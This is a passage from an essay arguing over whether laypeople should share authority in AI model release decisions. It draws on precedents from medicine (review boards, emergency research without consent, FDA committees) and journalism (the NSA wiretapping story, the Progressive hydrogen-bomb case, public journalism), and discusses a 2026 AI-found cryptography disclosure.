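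The case for sharing the decision is strongest in setting acceptable risk, since technical training doesn't settle how much danger other people should bear. A lay panel could set the standard before testing begins, and experts could then report whether the model met it. This order would prevent the company from adjusting the standard to suit a finished product. Anthropic invited suspicion of this when it both set and judged the standard for Fable 5's safeguards. Tests rarely produce a clear probability of disaster, so a rule such as "no more than a 1% chance" could leave the real decision to whoever makes the estimate. A condition that others can check might work better, such as hospitals having had 90 days to install the necessary fixes.

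Laypeople could set the priorities for who gets access first, and the company could then choose and vet the organisations. Security staff know which software runs on the most machines, but they have no special insight into whether a rural hospital should come before a large bank. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. That criterion is defensible, but a rule that counted only the people at risk would tend to put small countries last, and their residents might argue for a different rule. A panel could check afterwards whether the company had followed the agreed priorities.

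Review after release is probably the easiest task to share with laypeople, because by then people have direct experience of the model. Biologists can report that a classifier keeps blocking harmless work, and hospitals can report attacks. A panel could require the company to reconsider a safeguard or to justify keeping a model available. In an emergency, the company should restrict access immediately and explain the decision to the panel afterward. If a model's weights are to be published, laypeople would need to have their say before publication.

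### Taking authority back

Professionals who share authority voluntarily can stop. Dzur and Boyte discuss schools where a civic education programme, Public Achievement, thrived until the administration changed. Levine suggests that democratic professionalism is rare partly because technocratic and market-minded ways of working fit organisations' rationalised procedures better. A company that releases products on a schedule has many such procedures. But new staff don't always take power back. In Salt Lake City, the lawyers who replaced the founders moved away from the board's table and left more of the conversation to the volunteers.

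Sponsors can also weaken local participation for respectable reasons. In Vermont's Chittenden County, four community justice centres used local volunteers to handle more than 400 minor cases a year before any charge reached court. A 2024 law extended this approach across the state. According to the Vermont Legislature's *What does Act 180 of 2024 do?* (2025), the law requires local prosecutors to adopt a policy for such cases, which makes it harder for any one prosecutor to abandon the practice. But VTDigger's *A new Vermont law is expanding access to restorative justice statewide* (2025) reported that the attorney general's office would fund only one centre per county from July 2026 and had chosen Burlington's. Officials from the surrounding towns wrote that they felt "punished for our success" and asked the state to keep at least two. The state refused, and the officials accepted this,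 with a promise from Burlington to keep volunteers involved in each town.

A company's lay panel would have even less protection than Vermont's reparative boards. The state's commissioner needs good cause to remove a board member, and legislators would have to change the law to abolish the boards. A chief executive who had set up a panel voluntarily could dissolve it at any time, and would be most tempted to do so when it was about to delay a valuable launch.

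## The comparison with medicine

American doctors share far more decisions with patients and other laypeople than they did in 1950, mostly because courts, Congress, accreditors and protesters forced them to. Hospitals therefore can't abolish informed consent the way a company can dissolve a panel it created voluntarily. The authority laypeople gained varies widely, from the right to refuse surgery to a seat on a committee that only gives advice.

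### Consent and review boards

The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, published in 1847, treated doctors as trustees. It stressed a paternalistic duty to maximise benefits and minimise harms, and respect for patients' own choices came later (Mittelstadt 2019, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*). Courts did much to bring about this change. In 1914 New York's highest court held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about. Until then, the profession's own custom had generally determined how much doctors had to tell patients, and many states still use that standard.

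Informed consent gives a patient a veto over her own treatment, but no say over which treatments the hospital offers or how it treats anyone else. This kind of authority doesn't work for release decisions. A patient who refuses to use a chatbot can still be harmed by a cyberattack that someone else carries out with one. And if everyone affected by a model had a veto, no developer could release anything.

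Research boards are a more promising precedent because they decide for a group. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in untreated Black men for four decades. Under the federal rules that followed, an institutional review board must approve most research on people. A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution, though the same person can fill both places. It can't approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present. The institution may cancel a study the board has approved but can't go ahead with one the board has refused.

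A lay member has a vote on a board that can veto a study, and no AI company has given an outsider that much power over a launch. But scientists and staff can easily outvote her. Under the rules, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A board that reviewed an AI model on those terms would protect the volunteers who tested it but almost no one else whom the release might harm.

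### Hospital ethics committees

The best-known case of laypeople making a medical decision is mainly a warning. In the early 1960s the Seattle physician Belding Scribner found a way to keep patients with kidney failure alive indefinitely on dialysis, but his centre had 17 places and far more candidates. According to *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016), Scribner realised that, apart from a few medical exclusions, science could not determine who should get the places. He appointed a committee that included a minister, a housewife, a banker, a labour leader and one surgeon. It considered factors including candidates' age, sex, marital status, net worth and "future potential". When the press reported this, critics accused the members of judging people's social worth and called them the "God Committee".

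Scribner was right that the choice wasn't a medical one, and a developer deciding who gets early access to a powerful model faces a similar choice. His mistake was to let a few people he had picked make up the criteria in private and apply them to individuals. The committee also had to accept the shortage of dialysis as given. Congress largely ended that shortage in 1972 by extending Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people who needed dialysis. An AI panel that could only rank customers for access would be limited in the same way, because it couldn't question whether the company should release the model at all.

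Modern hospital ethics committees spread later and very quickly. Aulisio reports that about 1% of US hospitals had one in the early 1980s, over 60% by the end of the decade, and over 90% by the late 1990s. New Jersey's Supreme Court had suggested them in 1976, in the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose parents wanted doctors to turn off her respirator. Associations of hospitals and paediatricians later endorsed the committees as an alternative to government investigations of how doctors treated severely impaired newborns. In 1992 the main hospital accreditor began to require some mechanism for handling ethical problems. Avoiding outside interference was evidently part of the committees' appeal, as it might be for an AI company that sets up a panel.

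These committees are Dzur's medical example of democratic professionalism. He credits doctors and administrators with making a place for laypeople who are "incompetent to treat but well equipped to discuss ethical problems". Yet no layperson takes part in the scene that opens his book, in which doctors, staff and ethicists at a Bronx hospital discuss whether a patient, Adele Haber, should live or die while she lies in bed down the hall. A professional ethicist may question doctors' assumptions, but she is another expert. Dzur's earlier article *Democratizing the hospital* (2002) acknowledges that the source of ethicists' authority is unclear, and recommends democratic deliberation partly because it would let them get guidance from others and share responsibility for their advice.

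Hospitals have been slow to take that step. Whether patients should take part when ethicists discuss their cases is still unresolved, according to Eijkholt's *Patient Participation in Clinical Ethics Interventions* (accepted in 2025). Harvard set up a separate committee of community members, but *Harvard's Committee seeks to give voice to all* (2009) reported that it was working on policy, not individual cases. Leaders in the field have recommended adding community members to ethics committees for as long as the committees have existed. According to *Ethics committees are adding community members*, some committees are now doing so, but many had paused recruitment during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to write guidelines for rationing scarce resources. Hospitals therefore faced essentially the same question as in Seattle, with fewer laypeople than they had planned to include. Laypeople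 who do sit on these committees usually help give advice, while doctors, patients and families still make the decisions.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

AIDS activists gained more, and they did so by protesting. In October 1988 the group ACT UP brought more than a thousand people to the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Activists also objected to trials that gave dying people placebos or excluded anyone taking other medicines. Within about two years they had voting seats on committees of the government's AIDS trial network, where they helped decide which trials to run and who could enter them. This is task sharing in Dzur's sense, because laypeople helped design the research.

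The activists who succeeded had taught themselves a great deal of virology and statistics. This is evidence that laypeople can follow technical work, but it also made the activists less typical of the people they represented. They also disagreed with one another. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split off from ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving a new drug, saquinavir, and other activists were furious at the prospect of delay. A developer that consulted "the affected public" could expect similar divisions over whether to release early or wait. Researchers needed people with AIDS to enrol in their trials, which gave the activists leverage that hospital patients don't have over an AI company.

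### Emergency research without consent

Someone whose heart has stopped can't consent to join a trial, and doctors may have only minutes to treat her. Since 1996, US rules have let researchers enrol such patients without consent, under what the FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a narrow exception. This exception is the closest match in medicine for an AI release, because in both cases the people at risk can't each consent and nobody can identify them beforehand.

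The current text, in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, allows a trial only under these conditions:

- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to learn what works.
- The patients can't consent, the treatment can't wait for their legal representatives to do so, and researchers have no reasonable way to tell in advance who will need it.
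- Taking part could directly benefit the patients themselves, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment.
- Researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception.

While treatment could still work, researchers must commit to trying to reach the patient's representative or, failing that, a relative, who may object to the patient taking part. An independent committee monitors the data. Before the trial starts, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where they will run it and from which the patients will come. They must also publicise the plan, its risks and its expected benefits in those communities, and publish the results afterwards.

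The review board, not the community, decides whether the trial goes ahead. It needs the agreement of a licensed physician who has no other part in the trial, and the FDA must also authorise the study. The board sees what the community said before it decides, but *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* notes that regulators never clearly defined what the consultation was meant to achieve. The consultation is still better than a company surveying its own users, because the power to refuse the trial lies with the board rather than the researchers. If the board refuses, it must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them to the FDA and to any other board considering the same or a similar trial, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient board. An AI developer whose outside testers object to a launch has no comparable duty to tell the next testers.

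Public approval in these consultations has varied with the question asked. For *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) reviewed nearly 16,000 pages of FDA files and found surveys from 27 of 41 trials, with answers from 42,448 people. Approval was 86.5% for holding a trial in the respondents' community, 73.0% for being enrolled oneself, 68.6% for enrolling a family member, and 58.4% for the principle of research without consent. Researchers put these questions to different groups and in different words, which may explain part of the gap. An AI company would probably also get more approval by asking whether people accept a particular release than by asking whether it should be making such decisions.

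The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to end up in the trials. Among people whose race was recorded, Black people were 16.7% of the Americans surveyed but 29.3% of those enrolled at US sites. Men were 42.9% of those surveyed and 65.6% of those enrolled. Groups with more Black or male respondents tended to approve less, although group figures can't show how any individual answered. So the consultations probably overstated support among the people who bore the risk. Most respondents came from convenience samples of people who were easy to reach, for example at community fairs. The number of surveys per trial ranged from 6 to 7,453. The FDA had set no minimum level of public approval for trials.

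*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough effort. The trial compared ketamine and etomidate, two common sedatives, in 2,365 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, and held nine town halls and nine small discussion sessions. They also advertised the trial on social media and offered a medical bracelet to anyone who wanted to opt out. The work cost about $18,800 per site, not counting the coordinating centre's considerable effort, and took nine months once the trial expanded beyond its first hospital. About 92% of those surveyed either agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent, but this combined figure doesn't show how many agreed.

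The team changed patient documents and staff training in response to what people told them, but it didn't record how many changes it made or who had prompted them, so nobody can tell how much influence the consultation had. Patients' clearest authority in this trial came from the steering committee, where six patients served as full voting members and gave input on all major decisions, although the rule doesn't require patients to have this role.

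The 2026 Mythos releases fit some of the rule's conditions better than others. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders arguably met the condition about direct benefit, since hospital patients are safer if someone repairs their hospital's software. The general release of Fable 5 is harder to fit, because many of the people it put at risk had little to gain from it and Anthropic could have waited longer. People also can't opt out of a cyberattack, as they can opt out of an emergency trial by wearing a bracelet. Imposing a risk without consent is therefore harder to justify for an AI release than for an emergency trial, yet researchers had to consult the public before the sedative trial and Anthropic did not have to before its releases.

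### What patient involvement has been shown to change

The best measurements of patient involvement concern recruitment to clinical trials, which is very different from deciding whether to release a product. In *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018) pooled seven randomised studies and found that involvement raised the odds of a person enrolling by 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 100 of 1,000 people would normally enrol (odds of 100 to 900), a 16% increase in the odds would bring the number to about 114. The confidence interval allows for anything from one extra person to 30.

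When Crocker and colleagues added twelve non-randomised studies, the odds ratio rose to 1.87, but the results varied so much that enrolment could plausibly fall in a new project. In Arizona, church partners helped design and run recruitment for a diabetes prevention trial among Mexican Americans, and the odds of enrolling were more than 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, recruiting Black people with diabetes through churches was less successful than recruiting them through the health system, perhaps because people didn't want their congregation to know about their illness. Both studies had a high risk of bias.

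Who took part seemed to matter. The odds ratio was 3.14 where at least one of the people involved had lived with the condition under study, and 1.07 where none had. This comparison was exploratory and relied heavily on the weaker studies, but it fits the substantive argument for participation, which is a reason to choose people for what they have experienced.

The results are much weaker evidence about sharing authority. In the randomised studies, patients and laypeople mostly helped to write or deliver information for possible participants. Crocker and colleagues found no study that measured whether enrolment changed when patients helped choose a trial's question or design the trial. Many of the programmes also included other changes, such as new videos, which may explain some of the effect. The evidence on whether people stayed in a trial was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.16, confidence interval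 0.33 to 4.14). Higher enrolment only means that more people agreed to what the researchers wanted. This gives some support to the instrumental argument for participation, but it can't show that the resulting decisions were better or fairer.

### Mittelstadt's four differences

Mittelstadt doubts that AI companies can borrow medicine's ethics. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to those doctors use. He argued that year that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks: common aims backed by fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and legal accountability.

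He is still right about aims and duties. Doctors and patients both want the patient to recover, and the law requires doctors to put the patient's interests first. AI developers answer primarily to shareholders, and new state laws haven't changed that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to put the public's interests before their own. Giving developers a doctor's duty would solve less than it seems to, because a doctor usually owes it to one patient at a time. A release affects people whose interests conflict, so a duty to serve all of them wouldn't settle when to launch.

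The difference in history has narrowed slightly. Developers have argued about staged release since GPT-2, and restricting a dangerous model to defenders may be becoming a norm. But developers may never learn the effects of their choices, as Mittelstadt points out, whereas a doctor often sees the person she has harmed. A long history also protects people less than he implies. The Nuremberg Code set out the principle of voluntary consent in 1947, but the Tuskegee study continued for another 25 years and ended only after a newspaper exposed it.

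AI companies have made the most progress on methods. They now run detailed tests for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards. But medicine's methods include review boards, licensing bodies and accreditors that can overrule the person applying a principle. An AI company mostly applies its principles to itself, so better tests inform its decisions better but don't give anyone else a part in them.

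Accountability has changed too, because developers can now be fined for breaking their duties under state law. But people harmed by a release have no established counterpart to a malpractice claim. To supply the missing professional discipline, Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) also call for a binding professional code modelled on medicine's. They reason that an engineer who refuses unethical work today risks her job, but her employer would gain little by replacing her if every other engineer would refuse too. This would work only if nearly everyone with the skills accepted the code, including people in other countries.

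A code without enforcement probably wouldn't achieve much. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) cites an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, which found no evidence that the code of a leading computing association influenced participants' ethical decisions. The paper concludes that AI needs regulation more than further guidelines.

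The differences Mittelstadt describes between medicine and AI development are a good reason not to trust AI companies the way people trust doctors. They don't justify excluding laypeople from release decisions. If anything, they strengthen the case for outside involvement, because AI development has so little professional discipline to rely on. But they also suggest that an AI company would be less likely than a hospital to share authority unless it were forced to.

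### Is drug approval a better comparison?

A defender of the medical comparison can reply that Mittelstadt chose the wrong part of medicine. A doctor treats one person, who can refuse. An AI developer is more like a drug company, which sells a product to millions of strangers, answers to shareholders and loses money when approval takes longer. Patients don't have to rely on the company's good intentions, because the FDA examines the evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug, for which uses and with what warnings. Mittelstadt already acknowledges that private firms develop many therapies, and answers that strict regulation protects patients from the pursuit of profit. But if regulation provides most of that protection, governments could regulate AI releases without first turning developers into a profession.

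This is the better comparison for the release decision as a whole, though it has limits. The risks of a drug fall mainly on the people who take it, and they can usually refuse. The company can also measure those risks in volunteers before it sells the drug. With AI, much of the danger comes from what malicious users do to other people, and developers cannot recruit a representative sample of future attackers for a trial.

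Drug approval also gives laypeople limited authority. The FDA can consult an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside specialists, about a difficult case. The committee usually includes a consumer representative and often a patient representative, both of whom can vote, while the industry representative can't. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's vote. In November 2020, none of the eleven voting members of one committee accepted a disputed trial as primary evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three members resigned. Patient groups were among those who had pressed for approval, so giving affected people more power wouldn't always lead to more caution.

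The FDA also decides in most cases whether to convene a committee. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. Consumer and patient members can vote only when the agency asks them to, whereas a research board can't hold a full vote to approve a study without its non-scientist. A government that copied the FDA could therefore take release decisions away from AI companies and still give the affected public almost no part in them.

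## The comparison with journalism

American editors don't need a licence or a regulator's approval to publish a story. In this respect, journalism is closer to AI development than medicine is. Private news organisations under commercial pressure decide whether to publish stories that could hurt people who aren't their customers, and they can't take a story back once people have read it. Publishing is therefore most like releasing open weights. Editors can limit the harm only before publication, by waiting or leaving out details, much as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages. Some newspapers have also tried involving the public in their work.

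### The wiretapping story

In 2004 New York Times reporters James Risen and Eric Lichtblau learned that President Bush had secretly let the National Security Agency (NSA) monitor the international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. The paper held the story for more than a year and published it in December 2005.

The editors consulted the government at length. According to an internal NSA memo, *CI-030-05 Close Out* (2005), the administration sent national security adviser Condoleezza Rice and NSA director Michael Hayden to brief selected Times staff in October 2004 and talk them out of publishing. Greenway (2012) interviewed most of the people involved for *Anatomy of a Secret*. Officials told the editors that the programme had stopped attacks, including a plot to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with blowtorches, and that lawyers supervised it carefully. Executive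 editor Bill Keller and Washington bureau chief Philip Taubman agreed to wait, against the wishes of both reporters and their editor. Keller also thought that the paper couldn't yet say whether the programme was illegal, and he was wary of sources who wanted to hurt Bush by getting the story out before the November election.

Over the following year the reporters learned that administration officials had serious doubts about the programme's legality. Keller came to think al-Qaeda would already assume someone was listening. Risen had also put the story in a book that was about to come out. Keller told WGBH (2014) that the book raised the question again but didn't settle it, while Lichtblau said Risen "had a gun to their head". On 5 December 2005 Bush made a last appeal to Keller, Taubman and the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., in the Oval Office. Sulzberger recalled asking to speak to a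 few more people about the legal question and never hearing back, though Hayden didn't remember the request. The Times published the story ten days later, without some details that officials had said could help terrorists.

The story won a Pulitzer Prize, and the decision to publish has held up fairly well. Hayden still thought the decision was wrong when Greenway interviewed him, and pointed out that nobody can count the calls that terrorists stopped making. The delay looks worse. Democracy Now!'s *New York Times Admits Holding NSA Story Until After ’04 Election* (2006) reported that Keller had admitted in August 2006 that the decisive discussion took place "right on the eve of the election". The original article had mentioned only a delay of a year. The digital rights group EFF concluded that the government had lied to the paper about the legal dispute. According to a 2013 Times column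 quoted by the blogger Digby, Taubman later said he would have decided differently if he had known how much other surveillance lay behind the story. That year Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a much larger set of secrets, took them to other newspapers because he didn't trust the Times.

In 2004 the editors seem to have relied too much on the officials who briefed them, who ran the programme and had reason to keep it secret. Neil Lewis, who had covered legal affairs for the paper, told WGBH that any independent lawyer could have told the editors the programme broke the law. The editors couldn't have asked the public without revealing the story, but they could have asked a few outsiders with no stake in it. An AI company that discusses a dangerous model only with its government takes the same risk.

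### The hydrogen bomb article

The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, wanted to show that secrecy was keeping Americans from debating nuclear weapons. It commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, who worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. One of the magazine's outside readers passed a draft of Morland's article to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish it, and when they dismissed his advice, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

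The editors consulted the department too, but only about accuracy. In his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, federal judge Warren (1979) wrote that the managing editor had asked officials to verify the technical content. The officials replied that parts of the article were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it, so the government sued.

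The editors argued that the information was already public and that citizens needed it to judge nuclear policy. Warren disagreed. He found that some of the concepts had never appeared in public and could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, although nobody could make one in a basement. He also saw no plausible reason why people needed construction details for an informed debate. His main argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war. He barred the magazine from publishing the secret parts.

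The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, describing what he had worked out himself. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November. By then the lawsuit had arguably made the secret less safe. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that official statements in court had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right.

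The harm Warren feared has not clearly happened, since it's disputed whether any other country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979. This doesn't show that the editors were right to take the risk. Even The Washington Post, which had fought the government over the Pentagon Papers eight years earlier, urged them not to publish.

Warren's argument applies well to open weights, because a company can delay publishing them but can't withdraw them once they are published. On its own, though, the argument would justify delaying almost anything for which someone could describe a large enough catastrophe. A company also has to consider how likely the catastrophe is and who loses by waiting.

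Before ruling, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would have received security clearance and had ten days to work on the disputed deletions. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, partly because it expected other technologies to cause similar conflicts. The mediation never took place. The panelists would all have been professionals, but a developer could use a similar panel, with laypeople added, to let outsiders examine a secret decision before it took effect. Neither the Times nor The Progressive arranged such a review.

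### Schudson's three models

In a 1999 essay, the historian Michael Schudson distinguished three models of how journalists can serve the public. Under the market model, journalists give audiences what they want. Under the advocacy model, they promote the views of a party or cause. Under the trustee model, they use their professional judgement to decide what citizens ought to know.

AI companies mix the first and third models. They launch products that customers will pay for, but hold some back because their own experts think the public would be better off without them. In all three models, someone other than the general public decides. Market demand gives people some influence, but only over what they buy, and it gives none to someone harmed by another customer.

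Schudson used these models to criticise public journalism, a movement of the 1990s that wanted newspapers to help citizens deliberate and solve local problems. He regarded it as a reform within the trustee model, because journalists listened to citizens more but they and their employers still decided what to print. A real alternative would have handed some authority to citizen review boards or elected editors, for example, and the movement proposed no such transfer. Its founders were fairly open about this. The newspaper editor Davis Merritt compared the journalist to a referee who enforces rules the public has set, and he and the press scholar Jay Rosen wanted to keep journalists and citizens in distinct roles.

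### What public journalism tried

Merritt edited The Wichita Eagle in Kansas and was unhappy with how reporters had covered the 1988 presidential election. For the state's 1990 election, the Eagle surveyed residents about the issues that mattered to them, then repeatedly printed where the candidates stood on those issues and noted when a candidate wouldn't say. In 1992 it interviewed residents at length about problems such as crime and schools, and listed places where readers could volunteer.

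The Charlotte Observer in North Carolina built its 1992 election coverage around a "citizens' agenda" drawn from a poll of about 1,000 residents, and cut back on stories about polls and campaign strategy. When Senator Terry Sanford wanted to put off answering a question about the environment, the editor told him the paper would print the question with a blank space under his name, and Sanford answered it. In 1994 the Observer asked people in high-crime neighbourhoods what they needed and published their lists, and volunteers and city agencies responded to many of the requests.

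The Philadelphia Inquirer went further in 1999, when more than 600 people took part in its Citizen Voices forums over four months. Participants then questioned the Democratic candidates for mayor, and the paper organised its editorial coverage of the campaign around issues from the forums. Dzur uses the forums as an opening example of democratic professionalism.

These newspapers let readers help set the agenda but gave them no say in whether an editor ran a particular story, so Schudson's criticism is fair. But the Sanford episode shows that agenda-setting can matter when someone powerful has to respond in public. An independent body could do something similar with an AI release by publishing laypeople's questions beside the developer's answers, with a blank space wherever the company declined to reply.

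Lewis Friedland and Sandy Nichols of the University of Wisconsin counted 651 public journalism projects at 322 newspapers between 1994 and 2001, about a fifth of all American dailies. Nearly all the papers reported a good effect on their community, but they were judging their own work. Surveys in several cities found that residents who had noticed a project were more likely to say they were thinking about local problems, but people who already care about local problems are also more likely to notice a project. Citizen Voices didn't raise turnout in Philadelphia. Public journalism clearly changed what some newspapers covered, but there is much weaker evidence that it changed how citizens behaved.

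The movement had faded by the early 2000s. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation that had paid for much of it, stopped funding its centre for civic journalism. Editors at leading national papers had always disliked the idea because they thought reporters should observe public life, not try to improve it. Newspapers then lost revenue to the internet and cut staff, and readers could publish online without an editor's help. Seong Jae Min, a communication scholar, adds that the movement never defined itself clearly and ignored newspapers' commercial interests. The movement had depended on grants and sympathetic editors, and no rule required newspapers to continue without them.

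### Ombudsmen and press councils

Some newspapers employ an ombudsman, who investigates readers' complaints and criticises the paper in print. The Times created such a post, the public editor, in 2003 after a reporter had invented parts of his stories, and abolished it in 2017. The public editor could publish a column without the editors' approval but couldn't stop a story or make anyone answer questions. Byron Calame, who held the post in 2005, sent Keller and Sulzberger 28 questions about the delayed wiretapping story, which they refused to answer, according to CJR's *Calame Wants Answers, Bloggers Want More* (2006). A later public editor, Margaret Sullivan, got some answers eight years after the story was published.

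Calame also defended the paper's 2006 decision to reveal a secret programme for monitoring bank transfers, then changed his mind a few months later. In a column that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that he had given "too little emphasis" to two factors against publishing. A critic who reviews a decision after it is made can reconsider, and an editor may learn from that for the next decision. Someone reviewing the release of open weights could also reconsider, but too late to affect that release.

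Press councils, which usually include laypeople, hear complaints about many publications. The National News Council in the United States could only publish its findings, and it closed in 1984 after eleven years in which The New York Times refused to cooperate. Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation has more power, since it can order a newspaper to print a correction and fine it up to £1 million for serious, systematic failures. But it has this power only over publishers that voluntarily sign a contract with it, and The Guardian and the Financial Times never joined. AI developers could sign similar contracts with an outside reviewer, but the company with the most to hide might not sign.

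### Where the comparison fails

Editors insist on making the final decision themselves because they report on the government. Greenway quotes Philip Heymann, a former deputy attorney general, who suggested that a third party such as a judge might settle the hardest cases. Keller rejected leaving such decisions to the government. The wiretapping story supports him, because if officials could have blocked it, they would have hidden a programme of doubtful legality.

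This argument is weaker for an AI company, which holds a great deal of power itself and has governments among its customers. In June 2026, for example, federal agencies were in the first group to regain access to Mythos 5. A panel that could block releases would put a powerful company under scrutiny, rather than protecting the powerful from scrutiny as a panel that could block newspaper stories might. The argument still has some force, because many people get information from AI models, and a government with full control over releases could favour models that flatter it. That is a reason to keep officials from controlling a panel, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide alone.

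A model can also do more harm than a story because it can act. Morland's readers would still have needed a large industrial base and skilled scientists to build a bomb. Someone with a model like Mythos Preview can have it find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. This removes steps at which a person might fail, give up or get caught. But a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off access, which no newspaper can do with a printed story.

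Competition also affects journalism and AI development differently. Risen's book helped push the Times into publishing a story that the public had good reason to see. An AI developer is under just as much pressure to release a model when a rival is about to launch a similar one, but it faces that pressure whether or not the release is good for anyone outside the company.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

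On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to adopt those standards sooner.

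The comparison with journalism should work unusually well here because the companies were deciding whether to publish information, not whether to release a model. Warren's reasoning supports withholding the methods, because people can debate how quickly to replace old encryption without knowing how to break it, and the companies can publish the details later. The companies have been more open when less was at stake. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

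The decision not to name the algorithms is harder to judge. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the flaws weakened the affected standards or broke them. People online guessed that common encryption methods had failed and that banks might be exposed within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged that week and that a US official felt the need to say "bank accounts are not being drained". Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing unrelated theoretical attacks on the newer standards a few days earlier.

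A hospital could use the algorithms' names to decide which systems to upgrade first. But naming an algorithm might also show attackers where to look, just as the government's statements in court had confirmed Morland's design. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies weighed these effects correctly. A panel with security clearance, like the one Warren proposed, could have examined the question before the announcement.

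The consultation also resembled the one at the Times in 2004. The statement mentions consulting only the US government, and the NSA was again involved. The agency helps protect American networks, but it also breaks codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that few others know about. However, on 2 December it publicly called for an immediate upgrade, which it would be unlikely to do if it hoped to exploit the flaws.

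But the Times had reporters who kept looking for officials with doubts, and it had an interest in publishing what they found. In December 2026 the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements, and the White House promoted the companies' statement. The companies also used their statement to argue against slowing legitimate research of this kind, in which they have an obvious interest. They may well be right about the research, but neither they nor the administration was well placed to check the other for the public.

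Bank customers, hospital staff and others who depend on encryption could help set the rules for handling the next such discovery without seeing the mathematics. They could help decide how long a company may keep the name of an affected standard secret, which governments and organisations it must warn, and when it must publish a full account of what it withheld.

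## Who the affected public is and how much power it gets

Nearly everyone depends on encryption and could therefore claim a say in how AI companies handle weaknesses in it. People could make the same claim about many model releases. A company that accepted this claim would still have to decide which people to involve and how much power to give them.

### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments, and others have since extended it to companies. Fung and Gray use the example of a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but people outside the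 United States have no democratic way to influence him. An AI developer planning a global release is in a similar position to the billionaire.

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) gave the all-affected principle its most demanding form. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the argument, which can be applied to a model release. Suppose that releasing a model now would affect only hospital patients, while waiting would affect only researchers. If only the people actually affected may take part, the patients are entitled to decide if the decision is to release, and the researchers if it is to wait, so nobody can know whom to include until the decision has been made. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But the company could use the same money and computers in countless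 other ways, each of which would help or hurt somebody else, so the group keeps growing. Goodin accepted that, in principle, this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He knew this was impractical and wanted institutions to come as close to it as they could.

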